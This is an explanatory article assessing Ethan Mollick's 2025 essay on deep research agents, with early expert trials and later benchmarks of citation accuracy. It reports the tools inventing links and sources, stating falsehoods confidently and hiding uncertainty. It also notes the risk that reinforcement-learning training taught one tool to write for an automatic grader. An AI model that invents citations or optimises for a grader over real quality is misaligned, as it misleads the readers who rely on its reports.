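# Ethan Mollick's "The End of Search, The Beginning of Research" and its assessment of deep research agents

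## What did Mollick argue about deep research tools in February 2025?

A deep research tool is an AI product that takes a question, plans and runs many web searches by itself, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Google released one in December 2024, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released another on 2 February 2025, both called Deep Research. On 3 February 2025, Ethan Mollick published *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research* in One Useful Thing, his newsletter on AI. He argued that AI systems could now carry out research "with the depth and nuance of human experts" because two separate lines of AI development had converged.

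Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and co-directs its Generative AI Labs, according to his faculty profile, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*. He tries out new models himself. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he says he writes every post himself and asks an AI for comments only once he has a complete draft. He says in *Which AI to Use Now*, a One Useful Thing guide from early 2025, that he takes no money from AI labs. However, he advises a number of startups and talks regularly with industry leaders, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, an article about his 2024 book of that name.

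The essay is a very early impression. 2 February was a Sunday, and Mollick opens by saying that the news had arrived "over the weekend". According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the tool was then open only to Pro subscribers, who each got up to 100 queries a month, and was unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Plus subscribers had to wait until 25 February, so most people who read the essay that week could not have checked it against the product.

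### How the two tools worked

Dave Citron, a senior director for Google's Gemini app, announced Google's tool on 11 December 2024. The user types a question, and the tool proposes a multi-step research plan for the user to revise or approve. As Citron (2024) described it in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, the tool then searches, picks out interesting information and starts a new search based on what it has learned. It repeats this several times over a few minutes, then writes a report that links to its sources.

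The one substantive difference between Mollick's description and Citron's is how Google's tool searched. To Mollick, it appeared to gather its documents all at once, while OpenAI's went from one find to the next. Citron said Google's tool also searched in rounds. Citron was describing the design and Mollick was judging from the outside, so Citron is probably right about how the tool searched, though Mollick may have been right that the rounds did little for the finished report. Mollick's account of the models is more reliable. Google's tool ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that did not work through a problem before answering, while OpenAI's ran on a version of o3, a newer model that did and that OpenAI had not yet released.

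To use OpenAI's tool, the user typed a request into ChatGPT and attached any useful files. The tool then asked questions to clarify the request. OpenAI's launch post omits this step, but Mollick encountered it, and *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also includes it.

After that, the model made a plan and started to browse. It ran a search, read some of the results, and chose the next search based on what it had read. If one approach didn't work, it went back and tried another. It could read images and PDFs as well as web pages, and it could write and run small programs when a question needed arithmetic. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a document on the product's training and safety, gives the example of a user who asks what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden, which requires the tool to find the medal counts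 and then divide. Meanwhile, a sidebar showed a summary of the steps so far, written by a second, smaller model. After 5 to 30 minutes, the user got a notification and a report, with citations that could point to particular sentences or passages in the sources.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, so it did not have to write rules for which link to follow when. In this method, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. Over many attempts, the model learns a strategy. OpenAI created new sets of browsing tasks for this training. Some had a known right answer, which made them easy to grade. For the more open-ended ones, another AI model graded each attempt against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The tool therefore learned to write reports that score well with an automatic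 grader, and whether an expert would trust them depends on how good the rubrics were.

### From Reasoners to a narrow agent

Mollick's argument has two parts, and the first is about what he calls Reasoners, language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Older chatbots began answering immediately, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and could only work through a problem while writing the answer itself. Researchers found that models gave better answers when told to think step by step first, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoners do this without being told.

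Mollick described two advantages of Reasoners. First, companies can train them to reason well, and this training produces better chains of reasoning than a user can get with a clever prompt, especially in mathematics and logic. Second, and more important to his argument, a Reasoner's answers improve the longer it works on them, though with diminishing returns. Before Reasoners, Mollick wrote, the only way to get a better AI was to train a bigger one, which took a great deal of money and data. Now a company could improve answers by using more inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers a question, without making the model bigger.

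"Only" is too strong, because chain-of-thought prompting had already improved existing models without new training, as Mollick had said two paragraphs earlier. But OpenAI's launch figures support the main claim. In the company's internal evaluation on expert-level tasks, the tool passed more of them when it could make more tool calls (single actions such as searches).

OpenAI also reported results on GAIA, a public test of practical questions that call for web browsing and other tools. Its tool got 67.36% of them right in single attempts and 72.57% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts at each question. Roughly 64 times the computing therefore raised the score by about five percentage points overall, and by about ten on the hardest of the test's three levels, from 47.6% to 58.03%. Two data points can't establish a trend, and repeated attempts are not quite the same as one longer chain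 of reasoning. Still, the figures fit Mollick's claim that more computing at the time of answering helps and gets expensive.

The other part of Mollick's argument concerns agents. He acknowledges that experts disagree about the term, and defines an agent as "an AI that is given a goal and can pursue that goal autonomously". A Reasoner on its own only produces text, while an agent can also run a search, click a button or open a file, and then use the result. Combining the two lets the system take in new facts as it reasons.

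A result in OpenAI's launch post seems to show the benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, the model behind its research tool scored 26.6%, against 9.1% for o1, the company's first Reasoner. Later models have scored far higher than both. The research model was a newer Reasoner and also had web browsing and a programming tool, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from being able to look things up.

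In February 2025, Mollick argued that narrow agents were already good enough to have economic value, but general-purpose agents were not ready. A narrow agent does one kind of work, such as writing research reports. A general-purpose agent, which AI companies were racing to build, should be able to handle any task that a person can do on a computer.

Mollick's evidence against general-purpose agents was a trial of Operator, which OpenAI released only days before its deep research tool. Operator failed to finish the simple job of making an image for one of his posts and downloading it. The trial is rather weak evidence about what the underlying model could do, because it was one attempt at one task and Mollick reports that OpenAI's security restrictions on downloads caused part of the trouble. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, written just after the research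 tool launched, gives his result some support. It found that Operator struggled with even basic tasks, whereas the research tool looked impressively competent in early tests.

Mollick says little about why the narrow research agent succeeded where the general-purpose Operator failed, beyond remarking that even the best Reasoners were not ready for general-purpose autonomy. The research tool's design may be part of the reason. It mostly reads, so opening a useless page wastes only a few seconds, and a report can survive a few missed sources. Operator had to complete specific actions on particular websites, and the job failed if it couldn't. OpenAI had also trained the research tool on the same kind of task that users would give it.

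Mollick concluded that narrow agents could already do "work that once required teams of highly-paid experts or specialized consultancies". He rated OpenAI's report as near doctoral level and Google's as solid undergraduate work, and he expected experts to shift towards directing and checking such systems. He described general-purpose agents as a bet by the AI companies and saw OpenAI's research tool as a sign that the bet might succeed.

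By 2026 Mollick was describing general-purpose agents as working. In One Useful Thing's *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff*, from July 2026, he told readers that an AI with a computer to use could do the equivalent of many hours of human work in one go. In a task similar to the one Operator had failed at, he told an OpenAI model to download a 3D modelling program and use it to make an otter with a laptop on an aeroplane, and it did. In October Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, described giving a couple of sentences of suggestions to a single agent, which called up further agents as needed and returned with the research, charts and layouts for his post. These are one user's trials, and he picks the examples, but OpenAI's products have moved in the same direction. Its users have been able to run deep research inside ChatGPT agent, with a visual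 browser, since July 2025, and to connect it to other apps since February 2026. The distinction between narrow and general-purpose agents is now much less sharp than when Mollick drew it.

### The end of search

The essay's subtitle, "The first narrow agents are here", describes its content much better than the title does. Mollick never argues in the text that search is ending. He does not discuss what people use search engines for, or what would happen to websites that depend on visitors from them. He mentions Google as a maker of AI models and of a rival research tool.

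Mollick describes a change in what a person gets back. A search engine returns links that the person has to open, compare and write up, while a deep research tool returns the write-up, with the links as citations. The tool still has to search, possibly more than a person would have, since OpenAI's could draw on hundreds of online sources for one report. Its reports are also still limited by which sources it can reach. Mollick's essay mentions the lack of access to paywalled articles as a weakness of all such agents.

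The deep research tools of early 2025 were badly suited to everyday searches, such as looking up a shop's opening hours, because a report took between 5 and 30 minutes. OpenAI recommended GPT-4o, its ordinary chat model at the time, for real-time conversation. It also limited how many reports each user could request, because each one used a lot of computing. In April 2025, after OpenAI had added a cheaper version to raise the limits, free users could request 5 reports a month and Plus subscribers 25.

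## How did he test the two tools, and how much can the test show?

Mollick tested the tools on a question from his own field, which he described as highly technical and controversial: "When should startups stop exploring and begin to scale?" A new company can keep experimenting with its product or commit to one version and grow. He asked for high-quality papers and randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. He also told the tool to address problematic definitions and conflicts between common wisdom and the research, and to write for a graduate-level discussion.

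OpenAI's tool worked for five minutes and returned a draft of 3,778 words over 13 pages. It cited six sources and listed a few more references. In One Useful Thing, Mollick called it "honestly, very good", though he would have liked a few more sources. It brought together difficult and contradictory ideas and made some connections he did not expect. The sources were all high quality and included work by two of his colleagues, Saerom Lee and Daniel Kim. He saw no errors but wrote that he could not guarantee there were none.

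Mollick seems to have given Google's tool the same question, though he quotes no separate prompt for it. Its report had far more citations, but they led to websites of mixed quality. The summary was shallower, though solid and apparently free of errors. Mollick attributed the lack of depth to the older model the tool ran on, which was not a Reasoner. He was comparing two finished products, so he couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how each tool searched.

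### Three descriptions of OpenAI's report

Mollick gives three different assessments of the work of OpenAI's tool. At the start of the essay, he says it shows that AI can do research "with the depth and nuance of human experts". After reading the tool's report, he says he would have been satisfied to see something like it from a beginning PhD student. When he compares the tool with Google's, he calls its work "near PhD-level analysis".

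Mollick's test supports the comparison with a beginning PhD student, because the comparison is a professor's judgement of one document, and such a student might be asked to read the literature and summarise it for a seminar. "PhD-level" is vaguer because it could mean a first-year essay or a dissertation, which has to add something new to its field. The claim about human experts goes furthest beyond the evidence, because Mollick did not compare the report with an expert's review of the same question, and an expert would normally draw on many more than six sources.

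The software developer Simon Willison warned in his *Link Blog* on 25 February 2025 that a long report with references and a confident tone can make such a tool seem more capable than it is, as if a doctoral-level assistant had written the report. Mollick knew the research, so he was less likely than most readers to be misled this way.

### One question and one judge

Mollick's essay reports one question put to the research tools and one person's opinion of the answers. Mollick had tried at least one other subject, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025), a collection of early reactions, mentions a 30-page report he got on the history of tabletop role-playing games. But in the essay, Mollick grades only the reports about startups.

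He also knew which tool had written which report. He had been writing about Reasoners and agents for a long time, and OpenAI's tool combined the two, so he had reason to expect it to do better. He could have avoided this problem by asking a colleague to hide the tools' names.

The test's main strength is that Mollick knows the field, so he could recognise an important paper and had a fair chance of noticing if one was missing. Most users can't do this. In Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value*, Ben Thompson describes asking OpenAI's tool for a report on an industry. The report answered all his questions but left out a major company in the supply chain, a private firm with barely a web page. Thompson knew about the company only because a friend worked in the industry.

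The same knowledge makes it harder to generalise from the test, because Mollick put some of it into the prompt. An experienced qualitative researcher commented on One Useful Thing that the report was "not basic", but contained nothing new to them. The researcher added that Mollick "knew what to ask".

The Economist's *The danger of relying on OpenAI's Deep Research* (2025) reports that the tool tended to repeat popular ideas rather than the best ones. Unless prompted otherwise, it assumed that American income inequality had soared since the 1960s, although many experts think it has risen only a little or not at all. Mollick's prompt steered the tool away from this weakness by specifically asking for conflicts between common wisdom and research. Someone who typed only the question about startups might have got the common wisdom back.

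Six citations are also too few to establish how often the tool gets a citation wrong. Suppose Mollick had checked all six and found them sound, which is more than he says he did. By this reference's own calculation, a true error rate of up to about 39% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% level. If each citation has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is (1 − p)⁶. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

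p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

If 20% of citations were wrong, six citations would all be right about 26% of the time. Mollick would have needed 59 correct citations in a row to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably generous, since one misunderstanding can spoil several citations in the same report.

### OpenAI's figures of 15% and 9%

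Mollick also quoted pass rates from OpenAI's own evaluation of its tool. The tool's output was judged acceptable on 15% of research projects of high economic value and 9% of those of very high value.

Mollick may have the categories slightly wrong. In a copy of OpenAI's launch post dated 21 February 2025, the chart's labels are low, medium and high. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* gives a rate of almost 20% for low-value tasks and around 9% for high-value ones. If those labels are right, the 15% probably belongs to medium-value tasks, and the tool did worse on high-value work than Mollick thought.

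The Decoder also reported that the tool passed more than 20% of tasks that would take a person one to three hours, and about 13% to 14% of longer ones. OpenAI observed that the pass rate was more closely related to a task's economic value than to how long it would take. One of OpenAI's sample tasks was a chemistry question about how gas mixtures behave in glassy polymers, and the company estimated that the tool saved four hours on it.

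Mollick was right to complain that OpenAI had not explained its methodology. The launch post omits the number of tasks, the criteria for passing a report, and the pass rate for human experts. Without that last figure, 15% is hard to interpret, because a strict enough grader might fail many professionals too.

Even so, he wrote that his own testing suggested the figures were "not entirely off base". The test he describes cannot support this. If the tool passed only 9% of tasks like his, he had a 9% chance of getting a good report on his one attempt. His success is therefore weak evidence that the pass rate is higher than OpenAI reported, unless his question was easier or his standard lower. To confirm the figures, he would have needed to run many tasks and see most of them fail, and he describes no failure by OpenAI's research tool. If he meant only that the tool could do some valuable work,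 the report he got supports that.

The figures also weaken his claim that narrow agents could already do work that once took teams of highly paid experts, because the agents succeeded only sometimes. On these numbers, a client who relied on OpenAI's tool for its most valuable tasks would have got an unacceptable report about nine times in ten. Failed reports can still be useful, and according to VentureBeat, Mollick thought that checking the facts took less time than the AI saved. However, the user has to be able to tell which parts are wrong.

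OpenAI later published a much better explained measure of valuable work. *GDPval* (2025) compares the output of AI models with that of human experts on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* reports that industry experts rated GPT-5-high, a version of GPT-5, as good as or better than the human work just over 40% of the time, against 13.7% for the older GPT-4o. These numbers do not show how far the research tool improved, because they compare models with humans instead of measuring a pass rate. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5-high and GPT-4o.

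### Other early trials

Three weeks after Mollick's trial, Timothy B. Lee (2025) published the best-designed of the early trials in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*. He asked 19 readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, for difficult questions in their own areas of expertise. The readers included an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher. Lee sent each reader one report from OpenAI's tool and one from Google's, without saying which was which.

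Sixteen preferred OpenAI's report and three preferred Google's. If the two tools had been equally good and each choice a coin toss, OpenAI's would have won 16 or more of the 19 choices in only about one in 450 such tests, by this reference's own calculation. Mollick's ranking therefore has good support from people who did not know which tool had written which report. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Google's reports tended to be shorter and a reader may have preferred the longer one for its length.

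The panel gives less support to Mollick's description of expert-level work. Only seven of the 19 put OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional in their field. The lawyer said an 8,000-word report compared favourably with the work of an entry-level attorney. Most of the panel thought a person would need at least 10 hours to produce something comparable, and four said a week. These results are impressive for a few minutes of computing, but they are estimates by volunteers who read an AI newsletter, and Lee does not say that the volunteers checked the citations.

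Three journalists each ran a smaller trial alone. At Platformer, Casey Newton asked both tools how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of linked social media sites. OpenAI's report was 4,955 words long and took five minutes, while Google's was around 2,000 words and "shallower in every way". Newton then asked OpenAI's tool how it differed from Google's, and the report wrongly placed Google's launch after OpenAI's. He concluded that the tool was most useful to people who already knew something about the subject.

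Axios' *ChatGPT's Deep Research is a promising intern* describes five of the tasks its tester tried with both tools over several days, from planning a bar mitzvah to estimating AI's energy use. The tools made similar points, though OpenAI's often gave more detail. Both were better at summarising conventional wisdom than at finding new approaches, which fits The Economist's experience more closely than Mollick's. A Charter reporter used OpenAI's tool to prepare for an interview with a clothing company's head of strategy. After 15 minutes it produced a report that would have taken the reporter many hours, but some sections had no citations.

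Jason Loch's trial is the closest to Mollick's in design because Loch is also an academic specialist who judged reports on subjects he knew. In *AI deep research agents struggle with nuanced academic subjects despite bold claims*, Loch (2025) put two questions to the tools from OpenAI and Google and to a third from Perplexity, an AI search company. One was about how to translate an ancient Egyptian title, and the other was about the style British ministers use when writing formal advice to the monarch.

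Loch ranked OpenAI's tool first and Google's "a distant third", but he would not call even OpenAI's answers good. On the Egyptian title, the tool treated the nobility as hereditary, although historians do not know whether it was, and it relied heavily on Wikipedia and the fan site Fandom. At times he felt he was reading "an overeager undergraduate". Mollick had placed Google's report at roughly this level.

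Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Mollick's asked for high-quality sources, while Loch's were single sentences that did not. The subjects also differed. Material on the Egyptian title was scattered across books, articles and websites, and until recently much of the material on ministers' letters was only in archives. Researchers had published a body of papers on Mollick's question, and the tool could find enough of them to satisfy him.

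OpenAI's tool did much worse when the task was to collect exact data. In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes asking it for a table of measurements of immune responses after COVID-19 vaccination. He knew that one of his own papers contained hundreds of these measurements, and he found the table underwhelming, though he thought the written summary was acceptable as an overview. Kucharski compared such systems to a lazy and ultimately unsuccessful PhD applicant. He also objected to comparing them to PhD students, because supervisors train students to get better, whereas a tool that always needs close supervision is much less useful.

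OpenAI's advertising contained a similar failure. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, checked one number in a sample report from the launch post, the 69% share of Japan's smartphone market it gave to Apple's iOS. One of the two cited sources led him to survey data that put iOS at 36%, and the other had not shown 69% for over a year. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes six failures on questions whose answers its researchers knew. In one, the tool listed only 34 of a company's 45 products in a table that looked complete. FutureSearch chose these cases because the tool failed, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they involve a kind of task that Mollick did not try. He asked for a discussion of published research, which seems to have been what the tool did best.

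### The case that it is not a human-level expert

Raffaele Ciriello, a lecturer in business information systems, made a more general objection in *OpenAI’s new ‘deep research’ agent is still just a fallible tool*, published by the University of Sydney on 12 February 2025. He argued that the tool summarises without fully understanding what is important, misses recent developments, invents facts and cannot tell authoritative sources from unreliable ones. He also wrote that AI cannot question its own assumptions or point out gaps in knowledge. He ran no test himself and relied on other people's trials and general arguments about how AI works.

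Mollick's report is a counterexample to the strongest of these claims. A tool that could never distinguish good sources from bad would probably not have returned only high-quality ones on a controversial question, even when told to look for them. The tool also handled contradictory findings well enough to impress someone who knew the research. But one good report does not refute the weaker claim that the tool often fails in these ways, and OpenAI admitted in its launch post that the tool might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours.

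Mollick and Ciriello also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Mollick's test best supports the comparison to a beginning PhD student, who is not yet an expert, so that comparison is compatible with Ciriello's conclusion. Ciriello has the better evidence on recent developments. Mollick's question did not depend on the latest news, but Newton's did, and the tool got a basic fact wrong in its answer. In another case from Mowshowitz's collection, a user asked which player each basketball team would choose to guard LeBron James, and the tool often named players who had already left the team.

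## How reliable are the facts and citations in such reports?

Mollick found that the papers cited in OpenAI's report were real and that the links often took him to the quoted passage. He complained that the sources were few and that the tool could not read paywalled articles or books.

OpenAI listed more serious problems in its launch post. The tool sometimes hallucinated, presenting false statements or invented sources as fact. It also drew wrong inferences, though the company's internal tests suggested that it made fewer of these errors than existing ChatGPT models. It could mistake rumour for authoritative information, and it often failed to convey uncertainty, so a doubtful claim could read like a solid one. In the same post, OpenAI described the output as a "well-documented, verified answer", but "verified" is too strong because citations only let a reader check a claim.

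A report's citations can be good in four ways: the sources exist, they are trustworthy, they support the sentences that cite them, and together they cover the main literature. Mollick mostly checked whether the sources existed and were trustworthy. He only partly checked whether they supported the sentences that cited them, and he did not compare the list of sources with a fuller one.

According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. The evidence therefore comes from studies that each test part of this chain.

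### Whether the sources exist

Much of this evidence comes from the 100 research tasks published in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Specialists proposed the tasks, which cover 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers then collected the reports that several companies' tools wrote in response.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 4,121 links in those reports from OpenAI's tool and 11,309 from Google's, which by then ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a page did not load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had existed and later gone offline.

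By this measure, OpenAI's tool had invented 3.5% of its links and Google's 13.3%. Including pages that had gone offline, 10.1% of OpenAI's links and 18.5% of Google's were dead. At a rate of 3.5%, six links would all be genuine about 81% of the time, so Mollick's good experience was normal for OpenAI's tool. Rao and colleagues' description of their invention rates as lower bounds is doubtful, because the archive lacks many real pages, and any of these that had gone offline would count as invented.

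They also found that deep research tools invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with web search. The higher rate mostly reflects Google's tool, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's tool had a rate below the chatbots' average.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three chatbots a small program for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The researchers did not try this with the deep research tools, but the same check should work there.

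A reference can have a working link but an invented author or title. *Deep Research Agents*, a March 2026 medical viewpoint article by Wong, Ong and colleagues, gives much worse figures for references that list authors and titles. The figures come from a September 2025 study by Keplinger and colleagues, in which five deep research tools each wrote a review of dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool were identifiable, and about 70% were completely correct. Roughly 47% to 50% of those from Google's and Perplexity's tools had fake authors or titles.

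This result differs from the 13.3% for Google's links partly because Rao and colleagues did not check authors or titles. The dermatology study also covered only one subject. Wong and colleagues ran their own trial of OpenAI's tool, on biomarkers that predict how patients respond to immunotherapy, and found no errors when they checked every citation. They present it as an example of success.

### The choice of sources

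Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, tested the quality of the reports' sources and how much of the literature the reports covered. They took 100 published survey papers, which review the research on a topic, and for each one had a language model write a request that the survey would answer. They gave these requests to the tools, with a cut-off date and an instruction not to cite the survey itself, and collected the reports in July 2025. They judged each report against the expert's reference list in the matching survey.

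OpenAI's tool cited about 10 sources per report, and 38.5% of them were on the expert's list. Google's cited about 32, of which 14.5% were on the list. Mollick had noticed the same contrast five months earlier. The percentages probably understate the sources' quality, because they exclude good papers that the expert left out.

OpenAI's tool found only 3.3% of the experts' references and Google's found 3.6%, even though Google's cited three times as many sources. The surveys had 153 references on average, so a list of ten references would cover only about 6.5% of them even if all ten appeared in the survey. Li and colleagues treat coverage as a secondary measure for this reason, and because many references in a survey support the same point.

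That is reasonable for a reader who wants an overview, but not for one who needs every relevant study. According to Wong and colleagues, researchers who compared deep research tools with a published systematic review of myopia risk found that none could carry out a genuine meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. When asked to put the studies in a table, the tools often left some out or invented details. Kucharski had a similar problem with his vaccine data.

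### Whether the sources support the text

Citation accuracy is the share of a report's citations in which the source supports the sentence citing it. To measure it, Du and colleagues had a Google model extract each statement with its link, then read the linked page and decide whether it supported the statement. Li and colleagues had an OpenAI model look for the most relevant passage in the source, then compare it with the statement.

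| Measurement from 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (Du and colleagues) | 77.96% | 81.44% | 90.24% |
| Supported citations per report (Du and colleagues) | 40.79 | 111.21 | 31.26 |
| Cited statements that match their source (Li and colleagues) | 78.87% | 72.94% | not tested |

The two groups used different tasks and judges from different companies, yet their results for OpenAI's tool are within one percentage point of each other. Roughly one citation in five did not support the sentence it was attached to. At that rate, Mollick was probably either lucky with his six citations or did not check them closely enough to find the bad ones.

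A sentence can be true even if its citation does not support it. Li and colleagues also checked factual statements that had no citation by having two Google models with web access vote on them. The models rated 95.83% of these statements correct in OpenAI's reports and 92.21% in Google's. The facts may be more reliable than the citations, though statements without citations may also be easier to get right.

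Human experts can be much stricter than these automatic judges. In the dermatology study, more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's tool contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. The tool misread results, cited them out of context or added details that were not in the paper. A judge that only answers yes or no may accept a sentence that overstates a finding because the cited page supports its gist.

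More recent models have not solved the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent at the consultancy PwC and ran it with 14 models. With the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, yet the cited pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject could easily assume the claim is sound.

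These scores are lower than those of the 2025 tools, but they do not show that citations got worse, because the researchers tested their own agent and graded it strictly. If a passage had one citation at the end, they applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, and they failed any claim the judge was uncertain about.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained relevant. This complicates the idea that more inference-time compute gives better answers. OpenAI's launch figures supported that idea, but they came from graders who judged the whole output. A longer search can produce a more useful report while giving the model more material to mix up.

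### Where the errors arise

Many research systems divide the work among agents. One searches and summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and traced faulty sentences back through the logs of three open-source systems to find the step where each error began.

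In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator agent. The agent that wrote the notes made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of sampled sentences compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of its mistakes never reached the reports. About 31% of the errors in the reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

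Agents that summarised one page at a time were much more reliable. In one, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of such summaries contained a mistake. AI-Q's search agent summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of its sampled sentences were faulty. Combining sources seems to be the hard part, which fits the finding that citations get worse with more searching.

Hirsch and colleagues also measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by one. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source. These figures can't be compared with citation accuracy, because a missing citation lowers recall as much as a wrong one does. In a further trial with 50 tasks, AI-Q's recall was 64.5%, although 87.6% of the citations it gave were sound.

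Simple changes helped a little. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes raised recall almost as much, and increased the share of sound citations to 94.1%. The gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points, so they need to be confirmed in a larger test.

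Some errors have little to do with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 runs from each of two open research systems, with GPT-5 as the judge. Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, strayed from the user's request in 51 runs and made claims that its sources did not support in 25. Step Deep Research, which ran on a different model, rarely strayed but made unsupported claims in 80. The first system ignored contradictions between sources or relied too heavily on one source in 10 runs, and the second did so in 23. Only 44 runs of the first system and 13 of the second had none of these errors.

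### Paywalled sources

A tool that can read only free pages may rely on a weaker source because the best one is behind a paywall. OpenAI said at launch it planned to add access to subscription and internal sources. Since 10 February 2026, users have been able to connect deep research to other apps, or to any data source that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside data. They can also restrict its web searches to sites they trust.

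The update lets the tool read what a researcher's subscription covers if the library or database offers a suitable connection, but someone without a subscription gets nothing new. It also doesn't help with books and archives that nobody has put online, such as much of the material on ministers' letters that Loch asked about.

Restricting searches to trusted sites should reduce the risk that the tool mistakes rumour for fact. But the user has to know which sites to trust, and a short list could make coverage worse. The tool can still misread a good source.

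### Whether Google caught up

Mollick expected Google to close the gap with OpenAI soon, and within months it had done so in overall report quality. In June 2025, Du and colleagues scored each report against a reference report, with 50 meaning equal quality. Google's tool scored 48.88 and OpenAI's 46.98.

The two-point lead is weak evidence that Google was ahead. A Google model judged the reports, and the reference reports came from an earlier run of Google's own tool, so the method may have favoured reports written in Google's style. The researchers found, however, that their scores correlated strongly with human ratings on the Chinese tasks, so the tools were probably at least close. Google was slower to catch up on sourcing. In the July reports, its tool still chose worse sources than OpenAI's and had a higher rate of invented links.

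OpenAI's tool was well ahead again in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), which tested nine systems on 40 tasks. OpenAI's tool, running on GPT-6, came first with 83.08 out of 100, and Google's came eighth with 51.22. Google's ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models, so the test did not compare the two companies' best models.

This time the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A DeepSeek model ranked the systems in the same order on a subset of 20 tasks, but the ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of only 0.4 with GPT-5.5's. People agreed with the automatic verdict on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, which is better evidence that the scores are meaningful.

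Several of the researchers work for Meituan, a Chinese technology company whose system came a close second. DRACO, a February 2026 benchmark that uses rubrics from experts, has a similar conflict of interest because Perplexity built it and sells a deep research tool.

### Mollick's later statements about errors

In October 2025, Mollick wrote that deep research reports are "not error-free" but that the citations "tend to actually be correct". This was fair to OpenAI's tool at the time, since few of its links were invented and almost four in five citations supported their sentences. If the dermatology results are typical, it was too generous to Google's and Perplexity's tools. Even for OpenAI's tool, the DeepResearch Bench figures imply around 11 unsupported citations in an average report, which a reader can identify only by checking.

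In November 2026 he went further and wrote that jaggedness, his word for AI being strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem no harder, is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is not true of all research systems. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports and about 31% of those in AI-Q's, and unsupported claims were common in both systems that Yu and colleagues examined.

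Mollick may still be right about the strongest commercial models, which neither group tested. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's tool scored 86.09 out of 100 for evidence, the highest of the nine systems. But this score combines the quality of sources with how well they support the claims, so it does not measure the share of citations that are correct. The automatic judge's evidence ratings also matched people's in only 58.75% of pairs, the lowest agreement for any part of the assessment.

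Mollick's suggestion that the remaining problems are of a different kind has better support. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two research agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. In some runs they asked for special attention to long-term growth, without saying how to judge it. When the agent built on an OpenAI model named a stronger company, it weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft. The agent built on an Anthropic model looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth. A reader could check every citation in one of these reports without learning that another reasonable definition would have favoured the other company.

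## Has expert work become directing and checking AI, as he expected?

Mollick thought in February 2025 that narrow agents could already do the work of expert teams, but he expected experts and consultancies to stay. They would move "from doing the work to orchestrating and validating the work of AI systems". In other words, they would decide what the systems do and how their jobs fit together, and check the results.

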